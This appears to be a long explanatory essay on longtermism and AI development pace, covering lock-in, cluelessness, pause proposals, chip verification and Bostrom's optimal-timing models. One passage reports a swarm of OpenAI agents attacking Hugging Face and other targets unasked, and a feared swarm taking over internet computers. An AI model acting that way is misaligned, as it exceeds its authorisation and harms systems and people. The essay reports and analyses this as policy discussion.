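This argument is about what is technically possible, and it has two demanding conditions. First, engineers would have to be able to give an AI system lasting goals, which the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute say nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Second, someone would have to gather enough power or persuade enough governments to agree, and rival countries with similar AI might prevent either.

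Neither condition requires the goals to be good, and a short-lived advantage might be enough to start the process. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator whose power is secure for only ten years at first. The dictator uses that time to secure another twenty, during which the country develops AI that can keep the regime in place indefinitely. They think lock-in of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. MacAskill is more guarded in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, where he says he isn't very confident that such events will occur.

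People who think the effects of everything except extinction fade also face an awkward result. An AI that killed every human being might build its own civilization. If only the end of every civilization descended from ours, including the AI's, has lasting effects, then killing all humans would not have them, and the long-run case for preventing it would disappear. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that.

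The objection that effects fade over time probably holds for the great majority of decisions about AI, including most laws and product launches. But the long-run argument requires only a few exceptions, and a decision about who commands an AI army could plausibly be one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on AI should expire unless governments renew them, partly to leave time for moral reflection before anything becomes permanent.

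### Cluelessness

Even someone who knew that a choice would have lasting effects might not know whether those effects would be good. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who raids a village around 100 BC but spares a pregnant woman. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known this, and everyone is in a similar position, because small changes to people's days affect which children they conceive, and those children go on to affect others. Lenman concludes that an action's visible consequences are a tiny part of the total, and so a poor basis for judging it by its consequences.

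Hilary Greaves defends longtermism but takes the problem seriously. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she argues that cases like the bandit's are the easy ones. He had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than among anyone else's, so the unknown effects cancelled out when he decided what to do. The hard cases have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Limits on chip exports, for example, might give careful developers time to make their models safer, or they might intensify the rivalry that makes developers hurry.

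One of Beckstead's estimates has this problem. He supposes a 1 per cent chance that major nuclear powers go to war in the next 100 years, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. If faster development got humanity through this period in 99 years, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth. With 10 billion expected years at stake, that would add 100 years of civilization on average. Beckstead accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead. He doubts that the effects would exactly cancel, but the estimate isn't much help if we can't tell whether faster development adds years or removes them.

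The best reply is that some aims need much less foresight than others. A person can try to prevent extinction without knowing what people will do in the year 3000, because extinction would rule out everything they might do. Keeping a government removable similarly needs less foresight, since later generations can then correct mistakes that nobody sees today. Measures with these aims can still backfire. But people forecast social effects poorly even 30 years ahead, so cluelessness weakens the long-run case for speeding up or slowing down all AI development much more than it weakens the case for preventing specific irreversible outcomes.

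### How much future there is to protect

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the expected future is nearly as long as Beckstead assumes. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who think the risk of catastrophe is high should also expect a short future. If the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Ord has put the total existential risk for the next hundred years at about one in six. If extinction were that likely in every century, humanity could expect to survive five more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the number only to six, because every later century would be just as dangerous as before.

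Defenders of the long view reply that the risk may be high now and much lower later. Beckstead argues that if a long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk of destruction in any century is extremely small. Better political institutions or more effective surveillance might bring this about. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so far and stay low. To have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years at a constant risk, humanity would have to keep that risk to about one in two million per century.

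Nobody can rule such safety out, and even a small chance of it makes the average enormous. Beckstead admits that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finite one. He thinks that rejecting fanaticism would mean giving up other principles that seem obvious, and he offers no solution to this problem.

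A 1 per cent chance isn't tiny in this sense, but nobody has good evidence that the figure is 1 per cent rather than a thousandth of that. Thorstad's criticism therefore seems strong against the claim that the distant future outweighs everything else. It is much weaker against the claim that the long run deserves large weight, since even five centuries is far longer than any government plans for.

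### Whether future people count as much

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. They have sound reasons to discount money, since money invested today earns interest and later generations will probably be richer and gain less from each extra pound. These reasons don't apply to people's wellbeing. Economists also discount because humanity may not survive to enjoy a later benefit, and Ord would account for this by estimating the chance of survival directly.

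Ord rejects discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today would count for as much as about 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. He also cites experimental evidence that most people are roughly indifferent to when benefits arrive if those benefits go to others.

A more persuasive worry is that without discounting, the present generation might have to give up almost everything for the enormous number of people who could live later. That is a good reason to limit how much any generation owes, but it doesn't show that later lives matter less. Beckstead deliberately leaves open how much people today should sacrifice.

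A different objection comes from person-affecting views, on which choices matter only for how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Someone who holds such a view can agree that pain in 2500 is as bad as pain today and still see no loss if happy people never come into existence. Most of the value in Beckstead's 10 billion years would then disappear.

The main argument for such views is that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and nobody can be better off for existing, because a person who never existed would have had no level of wellbeing to compare. So having a happy child doesn't make the world better if nobody else is affected. Beckstead replies that, by the same reasoning, having a child who would live for a few years in constant pain wouldn't make the world worse, because that child wouldn't have been better off never existing.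 Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. A defender could count the suffering of possible people and ignore their happiness, but Beckstead finds no convincing theoretical reason to treat the two differently.

The impersonal view, on which the lives of all possible future people count, also has problems. In its simplest form, it implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Beckstead notes that some versions avoid this result, but they have other implausible consequences.

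Concern for the long run doesn't depend entirely on how many people there will be. Beckstead points out that a trajectory change can matter by altering the quality of future lives, even if their number stays the same. This is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view. Over two centuries, a tyranny and a democracy would lead different couples to meet and have different children. If life under the tyranny were barely worth living, none of its subjects could say they would have been better off under the democracy, because they would never have existed there. The strict view therefore implies that neither future is better for the people born into it. This seems a good reason to doubt the strict view, whatever one thinks about the value of adding happy people.

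### Caring only about people alive now and their grandchildren

Someone who rejects all of this and cares only about people alive today and their grandchildren still has a horizon of more than a century, because a child born in 2060 could easily live until 2140.

Much of the case for preventing a catastrophe holds even without counting people born later. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre set up at Oxford University, notes in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest risks from AI. For example, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering the chance that an AI catastrophe kills them all by one in 10,000 would prevent 34,000 deaths on average. At the department's value, that is worth about $440 billion.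 It is uncertain whether any particular measure would lower the risk by that much.

Lock-in also matters over this shorter period. If a ruler used AI to become irremovable in 2035, a child born in 2060 might live their whole life under that regime. It would make no difference to the child whether the regime lasted a million years or collapsed in 2150.

The case for small, slow improvements largely disappears over a shorter horizon. If the person in the earlier example counts only the next 100 years, a lasting gain of 1 unit a year is worth 100 units instead of 1,000. An advance of one year is worth about 20 units, even if it brings forward an end that was 1,000 years away, because that end is too distant to count. Progress therefore looks safer to people with shorter horizons, unless they think the catastrophe could come within the next century.

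People alive today also have a reason for haste that seems minor on the very long view. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and some of them would live longer if AI produced better medicines sooner. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept faster and riskier AI development than their granddaughter would. Bostrom's calculations of how much delay is worthwhile depend heavily on whose interests count.

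## Arguments for and against slowing AI down

People who want AI to slow down disagree about what to slow. Some would stop every large training run for a few months, while others would leave research alone and make companies wait before releasing the results. An argument against one proposal may not apply to another.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Training of models above a certain level | Use of existing models, small experiments | On a fixed date |
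| Conditional pause | Training or use of a model that tests find dangerous | Everything else | When safeguards catch up |
| Cap on computing power | Training or research above a set amount of computing | Work below the cap | When someone raises the cap |
| Slower deployment | Release to customers | Research and training inside the company | Model by model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work towards AI far beyond human ability | Weaker and narrower AI | When stated conditions are met, if ever |

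Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a general pause in AI development but supports a conditional one. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for slower progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But the same essay proposes blocking any model that reaches certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

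### Grace's case that slowing is possible

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early full defence of the idea. Grace (2022) observed that people who feared extinction from AI had spent over a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She wanted them to judge both plans by the same standard, though she only tentatively favoured slowing down.

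She disputes the claim that slowing AI is impossible, arguing first that people leave valuable technologies undeveloped all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also argues that coordination doesn't always require a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because it's obviously a bad idea, and if AI were dangerous enough to its own makers, spreading good information might suffice. Stigma can also hold people back, and countries with similar worries may pass similar laws without consulting each other.

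She also criticises a habit of treating small effects as zero. Even a temporary delay of two years can be worthwhile, because it would give the world about 16 billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that time would have to go on useful work for the delay to help. Public opinion and relations between governments can also change a lot in two years.

Grace thinks even ignorant regulators could slow AI, since it is easier to obstruct a complicated activity than to help it. Grace is probably right, but a clumsy rule could slow safety research as much as anything else, or move the work to a country without the rule.

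### The six-month pause that didn't happen

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

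No leading developer paused. Google said in May that it was training its first Gemini model, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, but only because such models took a long time to build.

Governments did more. By November 2023 Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. How much the letter contributed to these measures is unclear, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue.

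### What the extra time would be for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment (whether they act as people intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

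Amodei changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger.

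His point about 2023 is reasonable for safety research but weaker for institutions. Legislators and inspectors can start work before a dangerous model exists, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois will begin almost five years after the letter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) makes a similar case for society in general, whose institutions it considers already fragile.

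Public consent also takes time. Polls show that large majorities favor caution, but voters can act on that view only at elections. Any two-year delay in the United States would include a congressional election, while a six-week delay usually would not.

Slowing down a little can also make it easier to stop later. A government that has never held back a developer probably lacks the inspectors and legal powers to do so in an emergency. This is a reason to take even modest measures, and it doesn't depend on knowing how long alignment will take.

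### After the leaders agreed

Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Her guess came close to being tested on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

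Later that month President Trump met technology leaders at the White House. Six companies signed an accord that set no limit on how fast AI could be developed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic has since gone further on its own. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it is trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

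The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has estimated how much such steps would delay AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

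The leaders' agreement has so far delayed AI development by days or weeks, which suggests that Grace's guess was too optimistic. But less than three months have passed, and Grace was imagining leaders who were convinced that the danger was enormous. Most of the real leaders have said only that they favour more caution.

Lifland also doubts that test results can determine how fast AI development should go, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to show whether a model is safe enough. A conditional pause would therefore rest on contested judgements. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because an inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe. However, a cap restricts careful research as much as careless research.

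### Three attempts at a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, much shorter than the 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

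The statement replaced an end date with conditions, so a company can't wait out the prohibition. It didn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how a regulator would recognise the forbidden work. Nobody can tell beforehand exactly which training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban has to limit something measurable earlier.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would have countries destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. Their institute published a fuller draft agreement that November. It would restrict research on better training methods and forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate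 GPT-4 needed. The threshold is low to leave a margin in case methods improve anyway.

The third attempt was a lawsuit, which Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. In their complaint, they cite the executives' own warnings and object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

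Private groups can bring such a case only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the plaintiffs say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). An order against five American companies wouldn't bind their competitors abroad.

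### Rivals that carry on

Whether it makes sense to race a rival who won't stop depends on how dangerous the technology is. Grace shows this with a simple game between two players. Building AI costs 1 unit. If anyone builds it, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one player has built it, that player takes 10 from the other. With the chance of disaster at one half, a player's average result is:

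| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the other player if it is in between. Few people put the risk as high as 45 per cent, so this seems to favour racing.

But in the game, a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent. In a survey that Grace cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. Her payoffs are invented, as she says, so they shouldn't be used to set policy, but they do show that mistrust alone can start a race.

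A country that leads in AI could use some of its lead to slow down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wants an extra year or two, so even the whole lead wouldn't be enough unless the United States could also lengthen it, which he would do by restricting chip exports. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America can restrain China in other ways and has room to take reasonable precautions, though he finds Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

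Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, moving as slowly as they could without losing the race. The risk is limited to the months spent waiting, but that delay would shorten an already short American lead.

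The plan depends heavily on China wanting a deal. Grace points out that if China is the only reason American leaders won't slow down, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

Careful developers can also fall behind careless ones in their own country. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause, and Anthropic used it when it dropped its old commitment. The objection is much weaker against a law that binds every developer in the country.

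Even a developer acting alone shouldn't always race, according to another of Grace's models. In one example, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and AI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The developer should put all its effort into safety, even though it would then have no chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. In practice, a rival in a hurry might not use that work.

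### The build-up of unused computing

A pause could also make the next advance more abrupt, for example if governments froze the size of training runs for two years and then lifted the limit overnight.

1. Companies keep buying chips, so the computing power available doubles each year and reaches four times its starting level.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods through small experiments. If these make each chip three times as productive every year, they multiply its output by nine.
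3. When the freeze ends, a developer can combine the two and train a model with 36 times the effective computing power of the last one.
4. Without the freeze, developers would have passed through several models in between, and people would have learned from each one's failures.
5. The freeze has therefore replaced several small steps with one large one, without much delaying the final result.

Altman gave a version of this argument in February 2023 as a reason for building powerful AI sooner. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would have added to the stock of chips he was worried about.

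The first step assumes that companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for large training runs. That is more plausible now than in 2023, because they need so many to serve their customers. The second step assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate, which Heninger of AI Impacts doubts. If the freeze also stopped progress in methods, the jump would be fourfold. If it stopped the growth in chips as well, there would be no jump.

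The argument also holds only if the limit is lifted all at once. Regulators could instead raise it sixfold, wait while people studied the resulting models, and then raise it sixfold again. But a government that couldn't maintain the limit under pressure might not manage to lift it gradually either. The argument also depends on small steps being safer than a large one, and on developers being able to take the large step at the first attempt. Grace thought arguments of this kind could support either side.

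The build-up of chips and research is a strong objection to a short freeze on training alone. Slower deployment has a similar problem, since abilities would build up inside companies and then reach the public suddenly. A ban that also limits chips and research largely avoids the build-up, but it requires much more intrusive control.

### Power, permanence and lost benefits

Any strict limit gives someone the authority to grant exceptions. A body that licenses large training runs could protect the companies already in the lead, and a government that exempted its own military project would gain an advantage over its rivals and its citizens. Supporters of a limit can reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power, perhaps in whichever company finishes first. Sharing the authority among several countries would help, although each could then use its veto to bargain.

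Some people fear that a pause would never end. Grace struggles to see the reasoning behind this fear, but her own example of strep A vaccines shows that a temporary ban can last for decades. The conditions in the 2025 statement might also never be met, because a modest number of dissenting experts could prevent a scientific consensus. Expiry dates like those MacAskill and Assadi propose for treaties would reduce the risk of an endless pause, though companies might then spend the pause preparing to race. The fear hardly applies to a six-week delay, which is more likely to be too short to matter.

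The most certain drawback of slowing AI down is the loss of its benefits. A strep A vaccine that prevented a tenth of deaths would have saved about a million lives over 20 years. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace suggests that narrower AI systems could still do a lot for medicine, and perhaps more if talent moved there from general AI. The number of lives lost to a delay depends on how much medical progress needs the delayed systems. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's models in use, whereas slower deployment would keep finished and possibly useful products from patients.

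### Checking an international limit

A country that would stop only if its rivals stopped too needs a way to check that they have. The draft agreement from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, if each chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second.

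| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | About a month |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours |

Small clusters therefore pose little danger at this threshold, but an annual inspection of a large data centre would be nearly useless. Even if inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 per cent could exceed the limit within a month.

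Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Since a few factories make nearly all of them, governments could register new ones there. Inspectors could also check a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia built optional software of this kind in 2025. Chips bought before any register existed would be harder to trace.

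Next, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing without seeing trade or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. For example, a monitoring device might record some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could later repeat part of the calculation and check whether it matched what the company had declared. Combining methods would make cheating harder, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

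Engineers have not yet built some of these devices or tested them against a government determined to tamper with them. Post-training can also look a lot like serving customers, since the model spends much of it producing answers. No device on a chip can detect a researcher working out a better method on paper.

The methods that rely on people have made more progress. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. However, the evaluators work with the companies' consent, and Anthropic has already withheld some of their most informative evidence from the public. The US and China have announced nothing that would let either country's inspectors into the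 other's data centres.

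## How long a delay would be worth

Even if governments could enforce a limit on AI, someone would have to decide how long to keep it. Each extra year gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but some people will die waiting for the medicines it might bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay is worthwhile, considering only the interests of people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may get a better surgeon by waiting but may die first. Bostrom thinks this fits better than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today would eventually die even if superintelligence were never launched.

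### The simple model

The first version of the model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

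(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for a change in how good life is. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if:

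*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

These thresholds are easy to misread as recommendations. Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong, where a commenter described a different deal with the same average life expectancy. In that deal, someone kills 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on average life expectancy, and that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He added that many people also care about how evenly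 the years are shared.

### Waiting for safer AI

The more useful version lets people choose when to launch. Suppose the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and safety research cuts it by a fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

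If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives a stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). After that point, waiting longer would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would add.

The second column of the table gives this stopping point. The other columns give the best delay for four starting risks.

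| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | 5% at start | 20% at start | 50% at start | 95% at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The LessWrong version gives 14.3 years in the top right-hand cell, a typing error that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

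Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes. With progress of 90 per cent a year, waiting less than two years removes almost all the risk. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits. At 10 per cent a year, people should wait more than nine years, by which time about a fifth of those alive at the start would have died.

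The best launch date also differs from person to person. With a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress, the formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks grandchildren's concern for their grandparents roughly cancels this out.

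### Discounting and better lives

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years of life now, and the 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18. The longer one is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the threshold in the simple model falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

Discounting also lengthens the best delay, mostly where safety progress is slow. With a 50 per cent starting risk and 1 per cent progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. With 50 per cent progress, the best delay stays at 3.9 years.

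If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. Suppose a year of life after the launch is worth two years of life now, the starting risk is 50 per cent and progress is 10 per cent. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent then shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

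Some risks would be too high to justify a launch however good life might become afterwards, because people who die in the launch would miss that life. With a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent progress in reducing the risk, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, no matter how good that life would be.

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. With a 3 per cent discount rate and lives twice as good, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. But researchers made those estimates for lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of 1,400 years.

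### Moving fast, then pausing

So far the model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study that system and use it to help them.

In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until the system arrives. The yearly reduction then jumps to 70 per cent for about three and a half months, drops to 25 per cent for a year and is smaller after that. If the risk is 20 per cent today, the best pause before launch is about nine months, and the risk at launch is still about 9 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent today, the best pause is 1.3 years.

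If people could also speed up the first stage, the best policy in the model would be to skip all five years in both cases and then pause for 1.3 years, because safety work is more productive once the system exists. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes without measuring. It also requires developers to be able to stop once they have the system. He likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a nine-month pause would probably need the competitors' agreement. If developers hurried through the first stage, governments would also have less time to arrange that agreement.

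### Counting everyone who might ever live

By contrast, in his best-known work on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He held this even though he calculated that, if humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of at least 100 trillion human lives.

Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 per cent of a future lasting a billion years, whereas extinction would destroy all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

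In the 2026 model, the same one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about six months. If the risk is 20 per cent, the cut adds about 14 years to life expectancy (1 per cent of 1,400). But each year of waiting takes away about 27 years, because 2.5 per cent of people die before they can benefit.

Both papers multiply probabilities by benefits in much the same way, but they reach vastly different answers because they count different people's interests. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, a person who dies during the delay is one loss among trillions of possible lives. If only existing people count, extinction is bad because about eight billion people die, and a delay that lasts until they have all died is bad for the same reason.

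Bostrom hasn't abandoned the earlier view. He told LessWrong readers that the person-affecting approach might be one part of a more complex view, but that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He had planned to analyse the impersonal side as well, but said he might never do so.

### When the benefit is wealth

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but in his simplest model the benefit of AI is higher incomes instead of longer lives. In this model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society decides how long to use AI before switching it off for good, after which consumption stops growing.

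Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. In the model, each year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1 per cent, so people should switch AI off when the multiple reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more pound falls to a half if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3.

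| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists often set *γ* at 2 or more, so wealth alone seems to justify only a small risk of extinction. But in another version of the model, AI also halves the death rate, and people should then accept a risk of roughly 25 to 30 per cent even if *γ* is 2 or 3. A second car adds little for someone who already has one, but another healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the last. Jones's result therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion that the case for taking large risks depends mostly on medicine.

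Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology would speed up growth in many industries but might be dangerous, and people learn only over time whether it is. An industry that adopts it may not be able to stop using it. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs.

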